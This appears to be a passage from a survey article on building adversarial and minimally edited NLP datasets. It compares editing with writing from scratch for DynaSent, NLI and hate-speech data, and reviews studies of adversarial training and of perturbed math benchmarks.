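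Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question and estimated that a new one might cost 60 cents. The cost advantage of editing depends on that estimate, and for NLI Bowman and colleagues found that editing and writing cost about the same per example. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because workers saw how confident a RoBERTa model was in the right answer and kept trying to lower that confidence.

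Another defence is that people edit the right words. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced parts of the training reviews with random words. Replacing the words that workers had edited lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing the rest of the text lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. Although the edited words were the smaller part of a typical review, they contained most of what was useful on other kinds of text.

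BERT did better when trained with human edits than with edits from programs that reverse a review's sentiment. It scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits, 80.0% with only original reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with edits from four such programs. This supports human editing for sentiment, but it doesn't answer Joshi and He, who agree that the edited words matter but object that workers leave other relevant words unedited.

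Later work questioned whether edits should be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) described the changes made by minimal editing as simplistic and used a language model to make larger ones. In some settings, training on these larger edits produced better sentiment classifiers than training on edits written by people.

Huang, Liu and Bowman criticized edited training data but still recommended adding edits to test sets as models approached the highest possible scores.

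### Mathematics problems that no longer fit the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies minimal edits to problems from the hardest level of MATH, a widely used benchmark drawn from American high-school contests. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The simple edit changes the answer but leaves the method intact, often by changing a number. The hard edit is also small, but the original method no longer works.

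Every edited problem had to have a new answer, and a second annotator checked it. The team used the model o1-mini only to find possible mistakes, and rechecked every problem on which its answer differed from the annotators'. The result was 279 problems, each in three versions.

One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter therefore has to sit between the other two, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition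 as the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. The simple edits, which also changed the wording and the answer, act as a control. Because o1-mini scored no lower on them than on the originals, unfamiliar wording alone can't explain its drop on the hard edits.

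However, greater difficulty could explain much of it. The annotators deliberately chose changes that required harder techniques, such as raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, a later paper from 2025, also notes that the hard edits make the problems more complex. Gardner and colleagues had people answer both versions on four datasets, but MATH-Perturb has no such comparison.

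Huang, Guo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in 20 failures from each of two models. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's failures (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to applying a remembered method or goal. With such a small sample, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. In one of its 8 cases, an edit had changed "find all integer values" to "find the smallest", but o1-mini still listed every value in a quarter of its attempts.

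The models had probably learned a method rather than the text of particular problems. MATH has separate training and test problems, and the edited set draws on both. If models had memorised individual training problems, edits to those should have lowered scores more than edits to test problems. o1-mini's score dropped 14.6 points on training problems and 17.4 on test problems. This is weak evidence, because MATH's test problems are also public and may have been in the training data.

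Giving a model the original problem and its solution as an example nearly always helped with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it fixed many errors but also led models to copy the wrong method on problems they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than five points.

### Edited problems and newer models

The MATH-Perturb leaderboard later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in early 2025. Today's leading models are much stronger, so these scores can't show how much the gap on hard edits has narrowed. The unedited problems no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-problem selection from MATH, stopped adding new models after the top three had all scored between 96.0% and 96.4%.

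Other edited sets suggest that the kind of edit matters more as models improve. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) rewords problems. One model with fewer than two billion parameters lost 9.6 points on the reworded versions, while GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, or about four problems in 520.

*RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to make them harder. Across 23 models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% of its original value. GPT-5 stayed at 100% on one set and fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on the other, the 2024 AIME, a difference of only two of its 30 problems.

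Outside mathematics contests, *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in factual claims and asks models whether the claims are true. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.8% on the unaltered claims. With one style of prompt, four of the six kinds of alteration raised its accuracy to between 85% and 91%, but the other two cut it to 25.5% and 21.6%, failures that an average over all six would have hidden.

*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) found a similar spread in scores on edited school mathematics problems in Bangla. The best models scored nearly 90% on one kind of edit. On "critical thinking" edits, no model scored above 31.8%, and Qwen3-32B scored 6.6%. In GSM-Plus, an earlier English benchmark with the same categories, that edit removes a fact needed to solve the problem, so the right response is to notice that it can't be solved.

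## Editing a given text compared with writing from scratch

For contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data, people edited existing examples, but nobody wrote new ones under the same conditions. Two projects published in 2020 used both methods, one on sentiment with a target model and the other on NLI without a target model.

### Review sentences written against a live model

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is a sentiment benchmark of 121,634 sentences with the labels positive, negative and neutral. Five crowd workers judged each sentence and could also choose "mixed". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

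The first round used existing sentences instead of newly written ones. Potts and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on reviews, then searched 8 million reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, for sentences the model might mislabel. Half of the sentences they chose were ones it had labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Some of these labels were right, because an angry review can contain a kind sentence, so the five judges had to decide which were wrong. The model was wrong on 47% of the round's sentences. For example, it labelled "With Alex, I never got that feeling" positive, but most judges saw no sentiment in it.

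For the second round, Potts and colleagues trained a new model on data that included the first round's sentences, and put it on the Dynabench website. Each worker got a target label and up to ten tries to write a sentence that people would give that label but the model wouldn't. The task paid 30 cents, plus another 30 for a sentence that fooled the model and passed validation.

In a pilot of this task, some workers saw a sentence from Yelp that they could change, while others started with an empty box. Both groups wrote against the same model. The edited sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary. To control for length when measuring vocabulary, Potts and colleagues took five words from each of 100 sentences per group, counted the different words, and repeated this 500 times. On both measures, the edited sentences were closer to the natural ones from the first round.

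The workers who wrote from scratch tended to reuse tricks. Many realised that they could fool the model by reporting other people's opinions and rejecting them, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of their sentences follow this pattern, and some workers had favourite tricks of their own. In a large dataset, such habits become annotation artifacts. Potts and colleagues therefore switched entirely to editing after the pilot. They kept the freely written sentences only in the training data, marked so that other researchers could treat them separately.

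The pilot is weak evidence. Potts and colleagues call it small but don't report how many workers or sentences it involved, or how often each group fooled the model. The comparison with natural sentences also favours editing, because both the starting sentences and the natural ones came from Yelp. A sentence that keeps half of a Yelp review will resemble other Yelp reviews, whether or not readers would find it natural. The finding about repeated tricks is more convincing, since the two groups had the same goal and target.

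### Edits that weren't minimal

Potts and colleagues used the starting sentences mainly to give workers ideas, and didn't ask for small edits as the organisers of the 2017 contest had. In an example from their instructions, "The team did a great job" becomes "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted". If a model gets the first sentence right and the second wrong, the cause could be the sarcasm, the long ending or the word "unwanted".

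Some DynaSent workers made small changes to the sentence they were given and others rewrote most of it, but hardly anyone left it intact or ignored it completely. Each edited sentence counts by itself in the benchmark, so DynaSent has no equivalent of a break on a minimal pair.

Workers fooled the second model with about 19% of their sentences, compared with 47% in the first round. The first-round rate was higher partly because those sentences were selected to be difficult and the model was weaker. The second-round rate was also lower because workers often mixed praise and criticism. Nearly 30% of the sentences in that round's training data had a majority label of "mixed" or no majority label, and none of these could count as fooling the model.

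The second round's test set has 720 edited sentences, and at least four of the five judges agreed on each label. Potts and colleagues chose the sentences so that the target model would score 33.3, no better than guessing. The older model from the first round scored 56.8 on them, although it was trained on less suitable data. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to the target model, as with the questions in AdversarialQA.

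### Model scores on DynaSent

Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, tested newer models on both rounds. ELECTRA is a pretrained model similar to BERT and RoBERTa. The fine-tuned models were trained on DynaSent and film reviews. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, not fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 81.0 | 80.1 |
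| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| Estimate for people | 88.0 | 90.0 |

ELECTRA's score fell nine points between the rounds, while GPT-4o's fell less than one. This may be because the workers in the second round had attacked RoBERTa, which resembles ELECTRA more than it does GPT-4o. ELECTRA also had six times as much training data from the first round as from the second, which may also have contributed to its drop.

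The estimate for people comes from the judges' own votes. Potts and colleagues shuffled the five votes on each sentence to create five imaginary annotators, then scored each one against the majority. When all five votes agree, every imaginary annotator is right, and when one differs, one of the five is wrong. With equally common labels, this gives approximately:

human score = 1 − (share of sentences with one dissenting vote) / 5

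A score of 88% therefore means that one person disagreed with the majority on about 60% of the first round's test sentences, and a score of 90% means that this happened on about half of the second round's. Potts and colleagues consider these scores conservative estimates, since 116 of the 244 people who judged the second round's development and test sentences never disagreed with the majority.

They proposed treating a round as solved once a model reached the human estimate. By that rule, GPT-4o mini had solved the first round by January 2025 and was three points short on the second. Models have improved greatly since then, so that gap may well have closed.

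### Five ways to collect NLI examples

The other comparison had no target model. Bowman and colleagues had 19 professional annotators produce five training sets of 8,500 NLI examples. The baseline followed the MultiNLI procedure, with a sentence from Wikipedia as the premise and an empty box for each of the three hypotheses. Each of the other versions changed one thing:

- The premise was a whole paragraph.
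- Each box already contained a copy of the premise for the annotator to edit.
- Each box already contained a different but similar sentence from Wikipedia.
- The annotator saw a second premise, and had to write one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first.

One annotator was given a premise that described a standpoint believed to "promote" Deaf people's right to collective space. The annotator wrote a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote" and cutting the end of the sentence.

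Bowman and colleagues expected editing to be faster because it needs less typing, but all five versions took three to four minutes per premise. Writers presumably spent most of that time reading the premise and thinking of three suitable statements, and starting from a copied sentence doesn't make either easier.

Typing is a larger part of the work when the content is already fixed. For *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018), crowd workers turned questions and their answers into statements. Some wrote the statements from scratch, while others corrected a program's drafts. Writing from scratch took longer. Of 100 sampled statements written from scratch, 91 were grammatical and complete, compared with 97 of 100 corrected drafts, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers still had people write all of the evaluation data from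 scratch, because they worried that edited statements would keep patterns from the program's drafts.

### Fewer artifacts, but less useful training data

The next table shows results for models trained on each NLI set. The first two columns give RoBERTa's accuracy on further examples of the same kind, first when given only the hypothesis and then when given both texts. Guessing would score about 33%. The last two columns give average scores on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, for RoBERTa and for XLNet, a pretrained model with a different design. For these scores, Bowman and colleagues trained each model on the NLI examples before training it on each SuperGLUE task.

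| NLI training data | Hypothesis only | Both texts | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Empty boxes | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Empty boxes, paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edited copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 | 67.2 |

The version with a second premise produced only entailments and contradictions, so its accuracy isn't comparable with that of the other versions. Its SuperGLUE averages, 69.2 and 66.3, were the lowest of the five.

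Editing the premise removed most of the annotation artifacts. A model given only the hypothesis scored 57.9% on the freely written examples and 40.4% on the edited ones. Bad labels are an unlikely explanation for the drop, because accuracy with both the premise and the hypothesis fell by only two points. The sets used for this test were small (at least 300 examples each), but the same models showed a similar gap on MultiNLI (52.2% against 39.4%).

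The likely reason is that all three hypotheses start as the same sentence. Most of its words remain in all three, so those words don't help predict the label. The habit of writing "never" in contradictions also disappeared. In the edited set, the word most closely tied to a label was "years", and only 135 of the 239 hypotheses containing it were neutral.

A hypothesis-only model can't detect every shortcut, however. On average, an edited neutral hypothesis had 4.3 words that weren't in the premise, while an edited entailment had 2.5. A model that sees both texts could use this difference without understanding either. The freely written set had a similar difference, so editing neither caused nor removed it.

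The edited examples were less useful for learning other tasks. Training on freely written examples raised RoBERTa's SuperGLUE average by 4.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for edited premises. This difference is more convincing because the annotators wrote from scratch first, so they had received more feedback by the time they edited premises.

The published averages appear to be too low, probably because Bowman and colleagues divided the sum of eight task scores by nine. With the freely written data, RoBERTa's scores add up to about 650, which gives 81.2 when divided by eight and 72.2 when divided by nine. The other rows follow the same pattern. Correcting the averages doesn't change the ranking, and the corrected gap between free writing and editing is 2.9 points for RoBERTa and 0.8 for XLNet.

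Nearly half of RoBERTa's gap comes from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa scored 76.9% on it after training on free writing and 65.4% after training on edited premises, while XLNet did slightly better with the edited premises. Bowman and colleagues note that few of their models beat chance on this task. RoBERTa's gap averages about two points on the other seven tasks. The evidence that free writing transfers better is fairly good, but the size of the advantage depends on the model and the task.

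Results on NLI itself were mixed. A model trained on edited similar sentences scored 82.6% on MultiNLI, slightly above the 81.5% for one trained on free writing. On a set of harder examples written by experts, the model trained on free writing did better than those trained on either kind of editing.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that writing from scratch encourages creativity that helps with training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They thought their other methods might still be useful for test data. Howard and colleagues found that, for sentiment, their larger, machine-written edits helped only if the new texts stayed fairly similar to the originals.

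### Giving free writers more direction

People who write from scratch can still be discouraged from repeating the same patterns. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided 99 crowd workers into three groups. All of them wrote NLI hypotheses from scratch over five weekly rounds, with no target model. One group had no extra guidance. For the other two, linguists studied each round's data and banned five to seven words per label that had become too closely tied to that label. Workers in these two groups could also earn small bonuses for optional challenges, and one of the two groups could talk to the linguists in a chat room.

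One challenge was to write a sentence without using any noun, verb, adjective or adverb from the premise. Given "and she doesn't floss while driving", a worker wrote "The woman has an automated car", which is neutral. People are unlikely to produce that sentence by changing a few words of the premise.

The guided groups' hypotheses contained fewer clues than the unguided group's, and the gap widened over the rounds. Their examples were also harder for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, which by the end scored 87% on the unguided group's examples, 82% on those written with guidance, and 84% on those written with guidance and a chat room. But training on the guided examples didn't improve accuracy on MultiNLI or ANLI. As with editing, removing artifacts made the data harder but no better for training.

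Guidance raised the cost of an example only from about 38 cents to 50 cents, according to Parrish and colleagues, who valued a linguist's time at $40 an hour. The chat room brought the cost to 60 cents without any measurable benefit. Workers attempted the optional challenges in only 21% to 29% of their examples, and many said they would have tried more for higher pay.

Another way to avoid writers' habits is to pair existing sentences automatically and pay people only to label the pairs. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) used this method on similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia. Labelling costs less than writing, so the same budget paid for over 6,000 labelled pairs instead of about 3,000 written hypotheses.

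For news, the written examples were better for training. A RoBERTa model trained on them averaged 56.6% across nine NLI test sets, compared with 52.8% for one trained on the paired sentences. For Wikipedia, the averages were almost equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%. Vania and colleagues called human writing far superior, which is too strong for the Wikipedia result, but the paired sentences had no clear advantage in either case, even with twice as many examples.

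The paired sentences had artifacts too. In the news set, the two sentences of an entailment shared 47% of their distinct words on average, compared with 22% or 23% for the other labels. In the written examples, the average overlap ranged from 18% to 24% across labels. Two news reports that say the same thing often use the same words, so the choice of texts can create a shortcut even when no one has written anything for the dataset.

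### Writing first and editing afterwards

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) combined both methods in a project on hate speech, which it defined as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 entries in four rounds. In the first round, they wrote every entry from scratch while trying to fool a RoBERTa model. From the second round on, they wrote half of the entries this way and produced the other half by editing those entries to reverse the label.

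The annotators edited without seeing the model's answers. They were instructed to keep the text realistic, make the new label clear, vary their edits and change as little as possible. They might replace the targeted group with "the local council", deny the accusation or turn an insult into praise, as in "It's wonderful having gay people round here". The project used the model to find difficult cases and the edits to show what made each one hateful.

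Writing from scratch again led to repetition. By the second round, several annotators were using templates in which only the name of the group changed, some to cover many groups and others to exploit a weakness they had found. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. They had also assigned strategies for fooling the model, such as rhetorical questions or unusual spellings, and some annotators had written unrealistic text to fit them. In the next two rounds, annotators had to look at real hateful posts for inspiration and change them substantially.

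Annotators' individual habits remained in the data even with trained staff and edited pairs. In the second round, the model did well when the same annotators had written the training and test entries. When Vidgen and colleagues held some annotators' entries out of training, its performance on those entries dropped substantially.

A comparison of models trained on single rounds suggests that the edits may have helped. The table gives macro-F1 on each round's test set.

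| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only, all free writing | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only, half edits | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

The model trained on the first round failed badly outside it, while the other model did reasonably well everywhere. But the later test sets also contain edits, which favours a model trained on edits. The rounds also differed in other ways. In the first round, 65% of entries were hateful, compared with half in the second, and the assigned strategies were new in the second round. Vidgen and colleagues suggested training on only the original entries and testing on only the edits, and the reverse, but didn't do so in this study.

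The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. From the second round on, these figures combine entries written against the live model with edits made without it. Reporting the two separately would have shown whether edits made without feedback fooled the model less often.

Such a dataset is expensive. The annotators earned £16 an hour for up to four months and needed training, individual meetings and protection from distress caused by the work. Even so, 18 of the edits did not reverse the label.

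### Separating the starting text from the target model

Potts and colleagues compared editing with free writing, always with a target model present, and Bowman and colleagues made the same comparison without one. The two studies used different tasks, workers and measures, so combining their results can't show whether editing works differently under adversarial pressure.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, came closest to varying both. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for beating a target model, and some could ask a program for a draft question, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The study randomly assigned workers to 20 set-ups and collected 2,000 training questions for each set-up.

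Four of those set-ups form a two-by-two experiment. In the ones with drafts, the program was trained on SQuAD and showed its most probable questions first. The last two columns give the F1 of an ELECTRA model trained on the collected questions. The first column is its score on the part of AdversarialQA written against RoBERTa, and the second is its score on 12 question-answering datasets together.

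| Starting point | Target model | Median time per question | Questions the target got wrong | AdversarialQA (RoBERTa) | 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Blank | Yes | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Draft available | No | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Draft available | Yes | 61.1 s | 2.25% | 24.1 | 57.6 |

The target model made more difference than the drafts. On the 12 datasets, having a target raised the score by 6.8 points when workers started from a blank box and by 4.0 when they could get a draft. Access to drafts raised the score by 1.6 points without a target and lowered it by 1.2 with one. These last two differences are small, and Bartolo and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

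Drafts affected time more clearly, saving about 20 seconds per question when workers had no model to fool and almost nothing when they did. Probable questions are usually easy, so a worker trying to fool a model still has to work out how to make the question difficult.

Better-chosen drafts could supply some of that difficulty. When the program offered questions that the target model had already failed on, workers who weren't trying to beat the model fooled it with 4.02% of their questions, more than twice the rate for workers who wrote from a blank box and were trying to beat it. But training on the resulting data gave a score of only 54.3 on the 12 datasets, compared with 58.8, so a higher fooling rate doesn't guarantee better training data.

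This experiment leaves the original question partly open because the drafts were machine-written and optional, and workers asked for fewer than one per question on average. A cleaner test would give people a human-written text, require half of them to edit it, and show the target's answers to half of each group.

### The trade-offs

The table collects the evidence on six practical questions. "Editing" here means changing a supplied text, and the entries on attribution are for small changes.

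| | Editing | Writing from scratch | Evidence and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an error to a cause | The original gives a direct comparison | No comparison unless the writer adds one | Moderate. The advantage follows from the design, but many 2017 pairs still had several possible explanations |
| Naturalness | Closer to the source in length and vocabulary | Shorter sentences and repeated formulas | Weak. One small pilot by Potts and colleagues, with no ratings by readers |
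| Range of phenomena | Depends on the supplied texts | Open to any construction, but writers repeat tricks | Moderate. The Ohio State team ran short of sentences in 2017, and both Potts and colleagues and Vidgen and colleagues saw repetition |
| Artifacts | 40.4% accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 57.9% accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Strong for the method of Bowman and colleagues, weaker for editing in general, since edits to SNLI strengthened the link between negation and contradiction |
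| Cost | Same time for NLI, less for questions without a target | Little extra cost when the writer must find something difficult | Moderate. Several tasks give different answers |
| Use in training | Smaller gains on other tasks | Larger gains on other tasks | Moderate for NLI, where Huang and colleagues also found no benefit from minimal edits. Human edits did help with sentiment |

The results on artifacts conflict because the two editing tasks differed. Bowman and colleagues had annotators turn one sentence into three hypotheses, one for each label. In the SNLI project, workers edited a finished example to change its label, often by adding "not", so they could fall back into the same habit that affects writing from scratch.

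### What editing can't reach

The best argument for free writing is that some things never occur in the supplied texts. Suppose a construction appears in one sentence out of a thousand. In a pool the size of the one used in 2017, the chance of finding no example at all is:

0.999^521 = 59%

A breaker would have to search about 20,000 existing sentences to find 20 with that construction. Someone writing from scratch can produce 20 in an afternoon, which is why the 2017 organisers considered letting breakers write both sentences of a pair.

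Editors can add some constructions to almost any sentence, as the Utrecht team did with "hardly". Editing is much harder when the test depends on the whole situation. One strategy in Vidgen and colleagues' project was to use a word for a group in an unrelated sense, as in a complaint about a black cat that "really ruins the neighbourhood". The sentence tests whether a model reacts to "black" next to a complaint. A collection of real posts might contain no sentence that could easily be edited into such a test, and a large edit would amount to writing from scratch.

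Breakers who can edit only typical texts will tend to write examples that resemble those in ordinary test sets. A system that must handle unusual input, such as deliberate attempts to evade a hate-speech filter, needs tests with less typical examples.

The argument shows what people can do when they write from scratch, but the DynaSent pilot suggests that many of them need the kind of direction Parrish and colleagues gave.

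Someone writing from scratch can also create a minimal pair by editing the new text afterwards, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did. The edited version can then be compared with the original, and the subject doesn't depend on a supplied pool of texts. But the original wasn't written for an ordinary purpose, so a failure on the pair is weaker evidence of how a system will handle the texts it normally receives.

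## Whether training on adversarial examples makes models more reliable

Retraining a model on examples that people wrote to fool it usually raises its score on new examples of the same kind, as happened with AdversarialQA and with the offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues collected. A reliable model must also handle text that nobody wrote to fool a model. Two controlled experiments published in 2021 compared adversarial with standard training data, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

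### One round of questions against BERT and ELECTRA

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups to write questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a worker wrote five questions and highlighted the answers.

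Everyone earned 75 cents per passage. Workers writing questions against a model earned another 15 cents for each one it answered wrongly, judged by the same 40% overlap rule as AdversarialQA, so five wrong answers doubled their pay for a passage. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets that covered the same passages in the same proportions. If, for example, three of the five questions written against BERT for a passage had fooled it, those three went into a set of fooling questions. Three drawn at random from all five went into a random adversarial set, and three drawn at random from the standard group's questions on that passage went into a standard set. Each set had 11,300 training questions. The sets for ELECTRA had 14,600 each.

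The random adversarial set helps separate two differences between fooling questions and standard ones. Fooling questions were written to fool a model, and only the successful attempts were kept. Random adversarial questions were also written to fool a model, but they weren't selected for success. Comparing them with standard questions shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing them with fooling questions shows the effect of keeping only the successes.

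The separation is incomplete, though. The 11,330 training questions that fooled BERT came from only 3,412 passages, an average of 3.3 out of five per passage. If *k* of a passage's five questions fooled the model, a random draw from those five will on average contain a share of *k*/5 fooling questions. Across the whole set, that gives:

expected share of fooling questions ≥ 3.3 / 5 = 66%

At least about two thirds of the random adversarial set should therefore also be fooling questions, so any difference between the two sets probably understates the effect of selecting questions that fooled the model.

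### Gains on adversarial tests, losses on most others

The table gives exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer) for RoBERTa models trained on the three sets built against BERT. The first three rows are the AdversarialQA development sets, and the other rows are five of the study's 12 outside datasets.

| Test set | Fooling questions | Random adversarial | Standard |
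|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Models trained on fooling questions did better than those trained on standard questions on all three adversarial test sets. The gains were 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points according to the paper's text, but 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 when calculated from its table. Models trained on standard questions did better on all of the 12 outside datasets except DROP, which is arguably another adversarial test because its creators also accepted only questions that a model got wrong.

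The benefit on adversarial tests also depended on the model being trained. BERT gained at most two points from training on the questions that had fooled it, and on the set written against BiDAF it scored five points lower than after training on standard questions. ELECTRA did no better on the adversarial sets after training on questions written against it.

The table also includes models trained on the 23,100 existing questions that Kaushik and colleagues had used to prepare the two targets. RoBERTa trained on those questions alone averaged 46.6 across the 12 outside scores.

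| New training questions | Against BERT, new only | Against BERT, added to existing | Against ELECTRA, new only | Against ELECTRA, added to existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | 38.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 48.3 |
| Random adversarial | 42.6 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Standard | 43.9 | 47.7 | 45.6 | 49.9 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the gaps vary in size. Training on random adversarial questions gives scores about a point lower than training on standard ones, a small loss compared with the gains on adversarial tests. The large losses come from training only on questions that fooled a model, particularly BERT. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the existing data left RoBERTa more than four points worse than adding nothing.

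Wrong labels may explain part of that loss, since the questions that seem to fool a model also include some that the workers labeled wrongly. Other people checked only about 20% of the questions, and Kaushik and colleagues threw out all of a worker's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were bad.

The mix of questions changed too. Of 1,130 standard development questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the same number of questions that fooled BERT. Workers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and people, and asked about them less. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT gets less practice with simple questions that outside datasets are likely to contain. Of 100 randomly sampled adversarial questions, 18 needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 standard ones, which may have helped on DROP.

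### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what would happen if people kept collecting data for years. To make this affordable, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever, the physics of sound and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote NLI hypotheses about these paragraphs for 20 rounds, each lasting about a day.

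Wallace and colleagues ran three set-ups in parallel, each with different workers. In the first, workers saw no model. In the second, they wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model. In the third, they started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on all the examples collected so far. The researchers used only two labels, entailed and not entailed, to avoid arguments over the line between neutral and contradiction.

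Each set-up produced 11,000 hypotheses. At least three other people labelled each one, and it was kept only if all three agreed or if four out of five agreed after two more people had voted. About 7,000 remained in each set-up, and the final models were trained on all of them, including the many that had not fooled any model.

For the main test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without a target model. They dropped 21 that crowd workers often labelled differently. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

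Training on standard data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained set-up reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The accuracy of the model trained on data written against the fixed model fell between the two, and the differences between all three models were statistically significant.

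Some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 83.1% with standard examples, 84.6% with examples written against the fixed model and 85.8% with examples written against the retrained model. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the last set than with the standard examples.

Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still considered adversarial examples better value in the long run, since adding more standard examples had nearly stopped helping.

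### More varied hypotheses, up to a point

Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to more varied and complex examples with fewer annotation artifacts. The table compares equal numbers of hypotheses from each set-up. Similarity is the average word overlap between a hypothesis and its closest match in the set, so a lower score means the hypotheses are more varied.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
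|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailments among hypotheses that mostly repeat the premise's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The vocabulary figures are weak evidence because longer texts normally contain more distinct words. Hypotheses from the retrained set-up contained only about 8% more distinct words than standard ones, and they were 20% longer. The similarity scores are more convincing, and only the retrained set-up did better than standard writing on them.

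The drop in hypothesis-only accuracy is partly due to a change in the balance of labels. Always guessing "not entailed" would score about 58.5% on the standard data and 54.6% on the data from the retrained set-up. The hypothesis-only model beat those scores by about 17 and 15 points, respectively.

Some of that accuracy could come from learned facts rather than artifacts. With hundreds of labelled hypotheses about each paragraph, a model could learn that Faraday's mother was called Margaret without ever seeing the paragraph.

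### Why the two results are compatible

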